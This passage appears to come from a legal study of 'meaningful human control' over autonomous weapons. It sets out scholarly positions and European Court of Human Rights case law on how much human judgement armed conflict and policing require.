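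These measures can partly replace one another. If a crew cannot be sure that an area will stay empty, it can shorten the flight or watch the drone. Limits on use also narrow the general statement that the commander relies on when activating the weapon. An exclusion zone makes that statement more likely to be true, and supervision lets someone notice when it has become false.

The study finds that limits on the weapon alone will rarely be enough, because combat is too changeable. It considers human supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. But supervision takes people. The researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whom the study cites, proposed a formula for the number needed to operate robots safely:

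*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads, and the one extra person is a safety officer. A single drone with one payload needs three people, and a swarm of ten such drones needs twenty-one. The formula concerns safety and has no legal force, but it suggests that an army that buys a swarm to save on personnel may not be able to supervise it properly.

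According to Boulanin and colleagues, these measures must ensure that the user has reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the particular environment and exercises judgement and intent over the use of force in the particular attack. The demand for certainty follows fairly directly from the rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, since nobody can limit effects they cannot foresee. The demand for judgement and intent rests partly on ethics, because it is also meant to preserve moral responsibility. A lawyer could therefore accept the first demand as existing law and regard part of the second as a proposal.

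### Whether every judgement can come before activation

The sharpest dispute is over whether people may make all the legal judgements before they activate the weapon. According to the 2018 post from the European Society of International Law, they may not. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher are the best-known defenders of the opposite view.

One argument for autonomous weapons is that every commander already acts on a forecast. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time, and not every honest mistake is a violation. The law also has few rules on how to reach a judgement. Brehm reports that Schmitt and Thurnher envisage weapons that measure doubt about a target and adjust a preset limit on civilian harm. If a person sets those thresholds, the weapon arguably carries out that person's judgement, possibly with more recent information than the person had. For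 example, a weapon with good enough sensors could turn away from a building that families had entered since launch, whereas a cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates would hit it.

Lieblich and Benvenisti reply that some legal judgements cannot be made in advance because they depend on standards rather than rules. A computer can apply a rule, for instance by calculating where a shell will land. But "reasonable" and "feasible" are standards, which leave the answer open until someone knows the circumstances. An army that programs the answer beforehand gives up the discretion that the standard requires. On proportionality, Boulanin and colleagues argue that no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage can replace a person's judgement, because the two have no common unit.

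Military advantage poses a further problem because it often cannot be observed at the target. Suppose a commander decides on Monday that destroying a radar would justify a risk to five civilians, because the radar threatens an air raid planned for Thursday. On Wednesday, headquarters cancels the raid. Destroying the radar is now worth much less, but no sensor on the weapon could detect the change, because the radar looks and behaves exactly as before. Headquarters could send the weapon an update, but people would then be exercising control during the attack, as Brehm requires.

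The dispute therefore matters mainly for weapons that operate for a long time or over a wide area. A judgement made just before launch will rarely be out of date if a drone is active for ten minutes over a known air-defence battery, but Lieblich and Benvenisti have the better argument if it searches for targets for a week. Boulanin and colleagues report that both camps nevertheless accept the three kinds of control as a minimum. One camp thinks these controls compensate for the shortcomings of present machines and might become unnecessary as technology improves, while the other thinks the law will require them however good the machines become.

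Some armed forces have been cautious about letting a missile choose its own target, even during a short flight. The original version of Britain's Brimstone missile could search a designated area and pick its own target, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, so the request does not prove that the law required the change.

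### Control that varies with the mission

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single formula for human control can fit every weapon and use. They adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and propose rules for deciding which level a mission needs.

| Level | How people and machine share the decision | Where the model would allow it |
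|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen; attacks on people or crewed targets where no civilians are present |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can veto | Systems with exclusively defensive functions |
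| 5 | A program selects and attacks within a mission set at activation, with no further human involvement | No exception proposed |

The top two levels of human control are the default. A state could use a lower level only under an exception that other states had agreed to, and each exception would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering, swarming and learned decision-making as reasons to demand more human control, because these features make a weapon less predictable.

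The model can require little human control, as in a ship's defence against missiles. At 300 metres per second, a missile that the ship's radar detects 18 kilometres away arrives in one minute. If a person had to approve each shot, the approval might come too late. The defensive gun therefore selects targets and fires by itself while an officer watches and can switch it off. Level 4 control is enough here because the missile carries nobody and is military by nature, and there may be no civilians for miles.

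A loitering munition over a town is at the other end of the scale. It may circle for hours, during which the enemy can move a radar next to a school. Its targets are whatever it detects in flight, so nobody has examined them beforehand. Under this model, a person would have to choose each target. A crew that let a Harpy select its own radar there would be at level 5, which the model does not allow.

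The model's emphasis on defence is open to question. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the targeting rules apply equally to both. A gun that protects a base by firing at every approaching vehicle is also defensive, but it would endanger civilians who drove towards the base by mistake. The ship's gun is acceptable because its targets are plainly military, the surroundings are usually clear and there is no time for a slower decision.

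The same body of law governs the ship and the town. Amoroso and Tamburrini also keep the purposes of control constant. A person must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming protected people, someone must remain legally accountable, and decisions about life must rest with a moral agent. The model resembles reasonable care in this respect. Under the model, the amount of control already varies this much within war, so a different amount in policing is weak evidence that "meaningful human control" has two meanings.

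### Whether the law requires control or only lawful results

Some lawyers think it is a mistake to look for a required level of human control. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, considers weapons that keep learning from experience after deployment. Hua finds it far from clear that the law requires any minimum of human control over them, and thinks such control could become unnecessary or even make compliance worse.

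Hua's legal argument begins with the duty of "constant care", which no treaty defines. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, commanders should be continuously sensitive to the effects of their activities. Hua considers this guidance too general to show whether a machine that learns needs a human controller.

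The practical argument is that people may be the weaker part of the system. Intelligence data can overwhelm human analysts, and a supervisor who has less information than the machine and processes it more slowly cannot usefully correct it. Hua points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon far surpassed human players. A weapon with comparable skill might distinguish fighters from civilians more accurately and find ways of attacking that harm fewer people. Requiring a person to approve each attack could then lead to more civilian deaths.

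Hua replaces human control with a test from Alan Schuller, under which a weapon is acceptable if its compliance with humanitarian law is reasonably predictable. A weapon that passes does not need human control during its deployment. Hua would raise the standard from reasonable to optimal predictability, because developers may one day be able to program a weapon to minimise civilian harm.

The test is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a weapon might be unpredictable in its choices and still reliable in its results. Anyone can predict that a strong Go program will beat an amateur, even though nobody can foresee each move. But there is no agreed score for a lawful attack, as there is in Go. Someone still has to judge in advance how much military advantage the weapon should give up to spare a life, and the large advances in AI since Hua wrote do not settle that question.

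Humanitarian law also covers more than the results of an attack. The rule on precautions governs how people conduct it, and proportionality depends on the harm they expect. A commander who fires blindly into a town has broken the law even if he happens to hit only soldiers, while one who checks a target carefully may not have broken it if the attack kills civilians whom nobody could have known about. Schuller's test is consistent with this because it depends on what is predictable before the weapon is used. But somebody must make that prediction, and to make it responsibly that person has to understand the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Such prediction and understanding are forms of control under almost any of the proposed definitions. Hua's disagreement is therefore about whether anyone must remain able to intervene after launch.

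Four years before Hua's article, Crootof proposed an interpretive floor that lies between the two sides. Under this floor, meaningful human control can add to the targeting rules, because an operator with more control over an attack is more likely to be able to take precautions. But it must not weaken those rules by putting soldiers and civilians at greater risk. For example, some defensive weapons can engage an incoming threat before anyone knows it exists, so requiring active human thought about each engagement might expose troops to unnecessary danger.

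This floor answers part of Hua's objection. If evidence showed that human approval made a certain kind of attack more dangerous for civilians, Crootof's principle would count against requiring approval for such attacks. That evidence alone would not justify the army in giving up all control, because limits on area and time might still reduce the harm.

Under the floor, the required control also depends on what is feasible. If a crew has a secure video link to its drone and can easily call off the attack, the duty to take feasible precautions gives it a strong reason to keep watching. If the enemy is jamming the link, the crew may have to choose a smaller area and a shorter flight before launch. If the civilian harm would be too uncertain even with those limits, the crew must use another weapon or hold its fire.

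## Control over force used in policing

Unlike armies, police may not use lethal force against people based on the category they belong to, so they can decide much less before they activate a weapon. The right to life determines which decisions they must leave until the moment they use force.

### What the right to life requires

The most detailed case law comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention. Article 2 of the Convention allows state agents to use potentially deadly force only to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent a lawful detainee's escape, or to quell a riot or insurrection. The leading judgment on applying this rule, *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1995), concerned three suspected bombers whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar. The force must be absolutely necessary for the aim and strictly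 proportionate to it. This necessity test is stricter than the one the Convention sets for limits on freedoms such as speech. The court also examines how officials planned and controlled the operation. Afterwards the state must investigate, because a ban on arbitrary killing would achieve little if nobody reviewed killings by officials.

| Requirement | What people must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulate when officials may use force, and train them accordingly | Long before any incident |
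| Listed aim | Use force only for an aim that Article 2 names | During planning and when using force |
| Absolute necessity | Establish that nothing less harmful will do | When using force |
| Strict proportionality | Weigh the threat against the harm the force may cause | When using force |
| Planning and control | Organise the operation so that lethal force is as unlikely as possible | Before and during the operation |
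| Investigation | Establish what happened, whether the force was justified and who was responsible | Afterwards |

Legislators, planners and investigators can do their work at a distance from the weapon, but necessity and proportionality are difficult requirements for autonomous weapons to meet because they depend on facts that may exist only at the moment force is used. Pursuing a listed aim does not by itself justify lethal force. Brehm concludes from several judgments that an agent must reasonably believe that the person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even if the person would otherwise escape. For example, police must let an unarmed burglar run away if they could stop him only by shooting him.

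The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds many states outside Europe, and its ban on arbitrary killing leads to similar tests. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) draws three from the Covenant and UN policing standards: force must be necessary, it must be proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, said in its General Comment 36 (2019) that "arbitrary" means more than illegal and includes injustice and "lack of predictability", which matters for weapons whose behaviour their users cannot foresee.

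### Why the force must be individuated

Whether force is necessary and proportionate depends on a person's conduct, so describing the person correctly is not enough to justify force. In *Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), which Musco Eklund discusses, soldiers shot a Greek Cypriot in the buffer zone that divides Cyprus. The Court held that soldiers may not open fire automatically on people who merely seem suspicious, and must first assess whether there is an imminent risk of death or serious harm.

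Brehm draws on this case and a second one from Cyprus, about a border guard who had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Together, the cases mean that the authorities must assess each situation individually, even when someone ignores a warning, appears to carry a weapon or wears the other side's uniform. A sentry gun that reliably recognised rifles and uniforms would therefore not give police the information they need for this assessment.

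Brehm concludes that outside the conduct of hostilities, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every application of force. Brehm draws on Lieblich and Benvenisti, who also object to decisions made in advance because nobody then considers the person harmed as an individual, in the circumstances of the moment.

This is stricter than the minimum Brehm sets for hostilities, where periodic checks can be enough. It also applies to each use of force against a person rather than to an attack as a whole.

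Writing the legal test into a weapon, with an instruction to fire only at someone who is about to kill and whom nothing less will stop, would leave the machine to apply the law. A person could give that instruction in advance and always be correct, but only because it restates the law. A sensor can identify a radar by its signal, but an intention to kill has no such signature, and the same hand movement may produce a gun or a phone.

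Machines might become good at telling the two apart, but Brehm's standard would still exclude them because it rests on a duty to consider the person as well as on accuracy. It is unclear how firmly the case law supports that duty. The judgments concern weapons fired by people and mines that could not tell one victim from another, and none concerns a machine that can distinguish between people.

### Automatic devices on the East German border

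The nearest precedent on automated killing is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). From 1961, East Germany fortified its border with West Germany to stop its own citizens leaving, using anti-personnel mines and "automatic-fire systems". According to Brehm, the automatic-fire systems were fragmentation mines on the fence that went off when somebody disturbed a trip-wire. Prosecutors later counted 264 deaths at the border, including people whom guards had shot.

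After reunification, German courts convicted three former East German leaders over the deaths. The three complained to the European Court that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes at the time. The Court rejected the complaint because the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the mines and devices, together with orders to "annihilate" people who crossed, flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution and breached its international obligations. It also found that the killings were in no sense absolutely necessary, because the victims only wanted to leave the country.

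Musco Eklund infers that people must control each individual use of an autonomous weapon and assess whether it is necessary. Otherwise, a court would probably treat the weapon's effects as automatic and indiscriminate too. This prediction is reasonable but goes beyond the ruling. The Court was deciding whether the convictions were retroactive punishment, and did not formally find a violation of the right to life. A more discriminating weapon also could not have made the border regime compatible with Article 2, which does not allow force to be used to keep citizens in the country.

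The judgment also indicates that having a person fire the weapon does not make force lawful if that person's orders leave no room to hold fire. The Court condemned the guards' orders in the same sentence as the mines. In February 1989, a guard with complete physical control of his weapon shot and killed Chris Gueffroy, who was 20, as he tried to climb the Berlin Wall.

### Fences, signs and minefields

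The former head of East Germany's border troops defended the mines before the UN Human Rights Committee by arguing that they lay in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and clear warning signs. Brehm observes that supporters of autonomous sentry guns now use very similar arguments. The Committee decided the complaint on other grounds, but the European Court has since considered how far fences and signs can make up for a weapon that cannot tell people apart.

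One such case was *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey*. Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006) recounts that the state had laid mines near a village, on land where people used to graze animals. Nine-year-old Erkan Erol went in with other children to gather their sheep and lost a leg when a mine exploded. The minefield had warning signs and two rows of barbed wire, and the authorities had told the villagers about it. The Court held unanimously that Turkey had violated his right to life, because these measures did not keep children out.

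In *Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008), the government denied having laid the mines near the applicants' village. The Court did not decide who had laid them, because the authorities knew the mines were there and so had a duty to locate and deactivate them or, failing that, to mark and seal off the area and warn the villagers thoroughly. The Court found a violation because the authorities had not done this. A state that lost track of its own autonomous weapons, or found someone else's on its territory, would presumably have a similar duty.

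Brehm concludes that the broader a weapon's target profile is, the more people the state must keep away from it. A mine reacts to anyone heavy enough, and a simple sentry gun might react to anything warm and shaped like a human. Police using such a gun would have to keep out everyone who fits that profile and whom they may not kill, including any suspect who poses no immediate threat, so there would be almost nobody left whom the gun could lawfully shoot.

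Brehm does not think human rights law completely excludes automated zones, since the Court accepted that Turkey had laid its mines to protect its security forces. The two cases are also imperfect guides to policing, because both arose in situations widely regarded as armed conflicts and the Court did not make clear whether it was treating the mines as part of the hostilities.

The Court may also have become more lenient. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the Court's case law, criticised a later judgment on a child in a minefield. The Court held, by five votes to two, that a state could not achieve "complete protection", partly because human conduct is unpredictable. A government could cite this reasoning to defend a fenced sentry gun. But being unable to predict who will cross a fence is also a reason to have a person look before the gun fires, which is impossible with a mine.

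### Planning and honest belief

The judgment on the Gibraltar killings is relevant to control over force, although no automatic weapon was involved. In March 1988, officers briefed four soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces unit, about three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The soldiers understood that the suspects had parked a car bomb, that any of them could detonate it by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot them at close range. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

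The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. Force based on such a belief can be lawful even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The soldiers' own actions therefore did not violate Article 2.

In McCann v United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights found that the operation as a whole violated the right to life. The authorities had photographs of the suspects and could have arrested them at the border, but let them in. They also passed on guesses as facts. One soldier briefly examined the car from outside and reported that he could not rule out a bomb, but the others thought he had definitely identified one. The soldiers were trained to keep shooting, once they had opened fire, until the suspect was dead. The Court criticised this human reflex as "automatic recourse to lethal force", although no automated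 system was involved.

*Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* was decided by ten votes to nine. The minority, including Ryssdal and Bernhardt, agreed that the soldiers' belief was honest but rejected the majority's criticism of how the authorities had run the operation.

The finding about intelligence also applies to software. Suppose a program estimates a 60 per cent chance that a man is holding a gun, but the operator's screen shows only the word "armed". Much like the soldiers in Gibraltar, the operator would receive a doubtful assessment presented as a certainty. To give the operator meaningful control, the police would have to change the display to show the uncertainty, as well as provide a button to approve or refuse the shot.

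Musco Eklund doubts that the idea of honest belief can apply to a machine. A court might instead consider the operator's belief, but that belief has to be reasonable in the circumstances at the time. An operator who activated a weapon an hour earlier has no belief about a person who has just come round the corner. If Musco Eklund is right, a state that replaces an officer with an autonomous weapon loses a defence for mistaken uses of force, unless someone is watching closely enough to form a belief. The Court has not ruled on this. It might instead consider whether the planners had good reason to trust the machine, though Musco Eklund thinks that argument would probably fail.

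Musco Eklund also attributes to the Court a duty of "strict control" over operations that may involve lethal force, but in the judgment that phrase appears in a summary of the victims' families' arguments. The Court itself requires the authorities to plan and control an operation so as to minimise recourse to lethal force "to the greatest extent possible". This standard is demanding, but it sets out what control must achieve without prescribing a particular form of supervision.

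### What pilots must know

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Isayeva, Yusupova and Bazayeva v. Russia* (2005), information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Russian military jets had bombed a convoy during the Chechen war and killed civilians. Although this was a military operation, the Court assessed it under the right to life, as it has other operations in armed conflicts.

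Musco Eklund notes that the forward air controller, whose job was to direct the aircraft, was not at the scene and could neither see the area nor evaluate the targets. The authorities had announced a humanitarian corridor that day, but neither the controller nor the pilots knew about it. The Court held that Russia had not planned and carried out the operation with the necessary care for civilian lives. States need a system for informing pilots when civilians are present.

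Musco Eklund compares this arrangement to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The comparison is apt because the pilots, who flew the aircraft and released the weapons themselves, could have held fire but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. An operator who can abort a drone's attack but receives no information from the ground would be in no better position. The case does not establish how much an operator must see, or whether a video feed would be enough.

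### Rules that leave officers too much discretion

Some of the control that the right to life requires comes from legislation. A driver in Greece went through a red light and fled from the police. e-lawresources' *Makaratzis v Greece* describes how he broke through five roadblocks while more and more officers joined the pursuit and began to shoot. They kept firing after he had stopped at a petrol station, and hit him in the foot, arm, buttock and chest. He survived, but the European Court of Human Rights still treated the shooting as a right-to-life case in *Case of Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004).

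The Court found that Greece had violated Article 2, both because its legal framework for police firearms was inadequate and because it had not investigated the shooting effectively. The lack of clear rules had given officers "greater autonomy of action" and more scope to act rashly. *Joint Concurring Opinion of Judges Costa, Sir Nicolas Bratza, Lorenzen and Vajić* (2004) agrees that there was a violation but does not fully accept the Court's reasoning, which closely linked the state of Greek law to the chaos of the chase.

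"Autonomy" in this judgment means the freedom of police officers. An advocate of autonomous weapons could cite the case in their favour, since a machine that follows its program may improvise less than a large group of agitated police officers. But clear rules are only part of the requirement. Other judgments that Musco Eklund cites require national law to make the use of firearms depend on a careful assessment of the situation, including the offence and the threat the person poses. The law must also provide safeguards against avoidable accidents and exclude weapons with "unwarranted consequences". A parliament that wanted to authorise police robots would have to specify who makes the assessment, and a fixed program alone seems unlikely to satisfy the requirement.

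Many countries do not yet meet the existing standards for human officers. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns called for a concerted effort to bring domestic laws on the use of force by police into line with international rules.

### What human rights law adds to the usual list

These judgments are the basis for the elements Musco Eklund adds to the usual list: national regulation, assessments of necessity and proportionality, procedural duties and the ability to tell which body of law governs. The last matters because that law determines what the people in control have to assess.

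The duty to investigate affects how police machines should be designed. An investigation must be capable of establishing the facts, whether the force was justified and who was responsible, although the state does not have to guarantee that it will succeed. If only officials know what happened, the state may also have to provide a convincing explanation for the death. This would be difficult if the police could not reconstruct why their machine had fired, and Musco Eklund considers opaque machine-learning systems a particular problem. The Court also requires investigators to take reasonable steps to uncover racist motives. A machine has no motives but can carry bias from its training data, and the Court has not yet decided whether investigators must look for such bias.

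Some of these additions are better understood as conditions for a system in which someone can exercise control and answer for it than as control in the ordinary sense. A statute regulates the police whether or not anyone is supervising a robot, and an investigation begins after force has been used. The necessity assessment is different, because the person in control has to judge whether the force itself is necessary.

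Musco Eklund is less strict than Brehm, who requires personal engagement each time force is used, about how much a machine may do. Musco Eklund accepts that the need to individuate force narrows the scope for lawful autonomy but does not think it rules out autonomous targeting. Control over the surroundings, supervision with the power to intervene, and careful planning might be enough. The European cases support Musco Eklund's view that planning matters a great deal, but they do not show that it can replace judgement at the moment force is used, because the Court examined the soldiers' decisions in Gibraltar as well as the planning.

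### Whether policing needs more personal involvement than war

Christof Heyns argued in 2016 that the case against fully autonomous weapons is stronger in policing than in armed conflict. Police officers have a duty to protect the public, which soldiers do not have in the same way. Judgements about force under human rights law also require more personal involvement than those in hostilities. Heyns did not oppose all machine autonomy. He thought it could enhance human control if people kept meaningful control of the weapon, in which case they should also bear more responsibility for the result. He concluded that weapons without such control should have no role in law enforcement.

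Heyns, quoted by Brehm, objects that with algorithms, people decide to kill in advance, on the basis of hypothetical cases, before any emergency forces such a grave decision on them. This objection fits the test of absolute necessity well, because a committee that sets a robot's firing threshold always has other options, while an officer facing a gunman may have none.

Heyns also wrote that war and policing raise the same issues of principle. On this view, policing seems to require more of the same kind of control, which supports giving "meaningful human control" a single meaning, with requirements that vary between the two.

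Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not read the subtle cues that show whether force is necessary, weigh proportionality with human judgement, or calm someone down so that lethal force remains a last resort. A person who does not know how to respond to a robot may also panic, and the robot may mistake the panic for a threat.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, rests part of its argument on a prediction that machines will probably never interpret people as accurately as people do. That is a risky basis for a permanent rule when AI is improving so quickly. Technical progress is less likely to weaken the point about panic, which concerns how people react to robots. Human Rights Watch also objects on grounds of dignity, an objection that does not depend on how well machines perform.

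The UN Human Rights Committee took a more conditional position in General Comment 36, which recommends that states not develop or operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. The Committee's interpretations carry authority but do not bind states, and this one leaves open whether any such weapon could meet the condition.

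Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to require meaningful human control over the "use of force", a phrase it chose so that the duty would cover policing as well as war. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not cover police weapons, because that convention does not extend to riots or law enforcement.

### Less-lethal systems

For years, companies have advertised police robots that carry pepper spray instead of bullets. Brehm describes the RiotBot, whose maker promoted it for use in riot control and prisons and said it could fire more than 700 pepper-filled rounds a minute.

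Weaker force is easier to justify. An officer may use pepper spray on someone who violently resists arrest, even if nobody's life is in danger. But the officer must still judge whether this person is resisting and whether the spray is a reasonable response. Spray that makes a healthy adult's eyes water may be dangerous to someone with severe asthma. Rubber bullets and tear gas have killed people. According to Common Dreams (2014), Heyns warned the UN General Assembly in 2014 that the label "less lethal" may lead officers to stop assessing whether the force is excessive. He added that if officers are less personally involved, it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

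Brehm concludes that these systems need essentially the same individuated control as lethal ones. This holds even for a robot that only detains people, because human rights law restricts detention as well as injury. In *Gahramanov v. Azerbaijan*, a database error led border officials to hold a passenger at an airport. An official corrected the error, and the Court found that the short delay did not amount to a deprivation of liberty. A machine that relied on the same database might have held him for much longer.

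The argument weakens as the force becomes milder. A gate that locks when someone without a pass approaches also acts without individual human judgement, but few people would demand an operator for it. Personal control seems to become necessary when a machine can injure or confine people.

### An attacker whom only a machine could stop

The duty to protect the public can also be a reason to use an autonomous weapon. Heyns considered a hostage-taker who exposes himself for a split second, too briefly for a police sniper to react but long enough for a weapon with facial recognition to fire. Brehm leaves this open as a possible exception if the weapon operates within very narrow limits of time and space and under constant human supervision. The police would also have to be sure that the weapon could not hit someone else, such as a hostage forced to hold a gun.

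The force in this case is still individuated, even though no person fires the shot, so the case is less of an exception than it looks. The police have identified the man, watched what he is doing and concluded that only lethal force will save the hostages. The machine determines when to fire, and the police can switch it off if he surrenders.

A harder case is a gunman who enters a school with no police nearby, where an armed robot in the corridor could shoot him before he fires. No human would have made a judgement about this man, yet the shot might be necessary and proportionate, and the state has a duty to take appropriate steps to protect the pupils' lives. Heyns (2017) nevertheless held that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy, even where human rights considerations seem to favour using the machine.

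The risk of misidentification is also a practical reason for caution. The police already know that the hostage-taker is dangerous, but a school robot would spend nearly all its time among people who are not. If a network of such robots scanned half a million people on each of 200 school days and mistook an innocent person for a gunman once in every ten million scans, it would shoot ten innocent people a year. A government could hardly claim to have minimised the use of lethal force if automatic locks and a faster police response would have stopped most attackers.

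A shooting by a robot is also harder to justify than one by an officer. Musco Eklund points out that Article 2 permits force in defence of a person, so it would not permit force to protect the weapon itself. Brehm adds that taking officers out of danger removes one of the main justifications for deadly force. A robot can issue a warning and wait for a response, even at the risk of being shot.

None of this helps if the gunman is already aiming at a pupil. Requiring a remote operator to confirm the shot would meet Brehm's standard, but the pupil could be killed during the delay. If the robot fired without confirmation and shooting was the right decision, the killing might well pass the tests of aim, necessity and proportionality but still fail Brehm's. The European Court has not had to decide whether the right to life requires a human to make the decision in such a case, or whether a correct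 decision is enough.

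## When both frameworks apply or the governing one changes

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that can detect and track people automatically. According to a press report that Brehm cites, it has guarded airbases, a royal palace and an armoury in the Middle East, and airports, power plants and pipelines elsewhere. Human rights law governs force against an intruder at the palace in peacetime, while the targeting rules may govern force against a raiding party at an airbase in wartime. The law governing the turret could therefore change overnight, even if the turret itself stayed the same.

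The people who control such a weapon therefore need to know which law applies. This is difficult because human rights law continues to apply during war.

### Human rights law in wartime

Lawyers usually start from *lex specialis*, the principle that the more specific rule guides or displaces the more general one when both apply. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, relied on it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still prohibits arbitrary killing in war, rejecting some states' argument that the Covenant applies only in peacetime. But the law of armed conflict, as the *lex specialis*, determines which killings in war are arbitrary. On this reasoning, an army that attacks an enemy soldier asleep in his barracks does not violate his right to life, because the law of armed conflict permits the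 attack.

In 2004 the Court gave an opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel denied that its human rights treaties applied there, but the Court held that they did. It said that some rights in wartime belong only to humanitarian law, some only to human rights law, and some to both, but did not say which. A year later, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it repeated this passage but left out its description of humanitarian law as the *lex specialis*. Some of the 22 experts at a meeting convened by the ICRC took this as a sign that the Court was abandoning the principle, according to the meeting report, *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), but one omission is weak evidence for that.

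Lawyers also disagree about whether the specific rule replaces the general one, and this affects how much human control a state owes. Some think the targeting rules replace the right to life during hostilities, so an army that obeys them owes nothing more. Others think both remain in force and that an interpreter must reconcile them as far as possible. On this view, the army also keeps any human rights duties that humanitarian law leaves untouched, such as investigating doubtful deaths.

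The European Convention poses a special difficulty because its list of aims that can justify lethal force does not include defeating an enemy army. States may derogate from the right to life for "lawful acts of war", but Gaggioli notes that no European state had done so as of 2013.

The European Court of Human Rights resolved a similar difficulty in *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). British soldiers had captured an Iraqi man, Tarek Hassan, in 2003 and held him in a camp for several days. The Convention lists the permissible grounds for detention, and holding prisoners of war is not among them. The Court read the list in the light of the Geneva Conventions and found no violation, by thirteen votes to four. It limited this approach to conflicts between states, and to cases where the government asks for it. The dissenting judges thought that Britain should have derogated from the Convention.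 *Hassan* was about detention, so extending its reasoning to lethal force is an inference, but if the Court read the Convention's list of aims for lethal force in the same way, a soldier could shoot an enemy combatant who threatened nobody at that moment.

A state owes rights under the European Convention on Human Rights only to people within its "jurisdiction", which outside its territory usually means people or places under its control. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that nobody had such control in the "context of chaos" during the five days of fighting in August 2008, so most of the Convention's protections did not apply to Russia's attacks. Russia still had a duty to investigate the deaths. After the fighting stopped, the Convention applied in the areas Russian troops controlled.

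The Court took a different view of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). Russia had planned and carried out attacks across the country to seize territory. The Court held that Russia had thereby assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected, who were therefore within Russia's jurisdiction even during the fighting. It considered the right to life together with humanitarian law and found violations on a huge scale. Because humanitarian law did not permit those attacks either, the judgment does not show how the Court would rule on a strike that obeyed the targeting rules but whose target no person had chosen.

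### Strikes abroad

Autonomous weapons complicate jurisdiction because a state can use them in places where it has no personnel. The European Court's earlier rulings on attacks from the air are hard to reconcile. In 2001 it held that NATO's bombing of Belgrade did not bring the victims within the jurisdiction of the states involved. In 2007 it treated deaths from Turkish helicopter fire near the Iranian border as within Turkey's jurisdiction, regardless of exactly where the victims had been.

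Brehm, writing before the rulings on Georgia and Ukraine, explains how a machine could weaken the link further. The international lawyer Nils Melzer argues that a state able to carry out a targeted killing has enough control to be bound to respect the victim's right to life. But his argument concerns people whom the state has individually selected. If a weapon fires at anyone who matches a general pattern, its users have not individually selected anyone. A state might then escape its treaty duties by removing the person who would have chosen the victim.

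Brehm thinks states must not be able to do this. Some scholars argue that surveillance alone can bring people abroad within a state's jurisdiction. If so, surveillance by a machine that can also shoot those people must have the same effect. Brehm also cites a case in which the Netherlands had jurisdiction over a death at a checkpoint in Iraq that Dutch soldiers were not manning, which suggests that a state's own agents need not be directly involved.

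The Ukraine judgment supports Brehm's argument, because Russia's jurisdiction arose from planning and carrying out attacks, before it controlled the territory. But that case concerned a vast invasion, and a single drone strike might still fall outside the Convention. The United States does not accept that the Covenant binds it abroad. Customary law protects life in much the same terms, so the duty may still apply where no treaty does, but the victim's family might have no court that will hear their case.

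### Internal conflict, occupation and checkpoints

Even where both bodies of law clearly apply, someone has to decide which standard governs a particular shot. At the ICRC's January 2012 meeting, the experts discussed five hypothetical situations, and Gaggioli records that they disagreed widely.

The first concerned a member of an armed group in an internal conflict, asleep at home with his family. A small majority thought that soldiers could attack him under the targeting rules, because they considered his role in the group decisive. The minority wanted to apply whichever rules best matched the facts. His membership favoured the targeting rules, but he was alone, asleep and easy to arrest, which favoured law enforcement. The two sides differed less in practice, because most of the majority thought that a reasonable commander would probably order his capture, both for the intelligence he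 might provide and to win over the local population.

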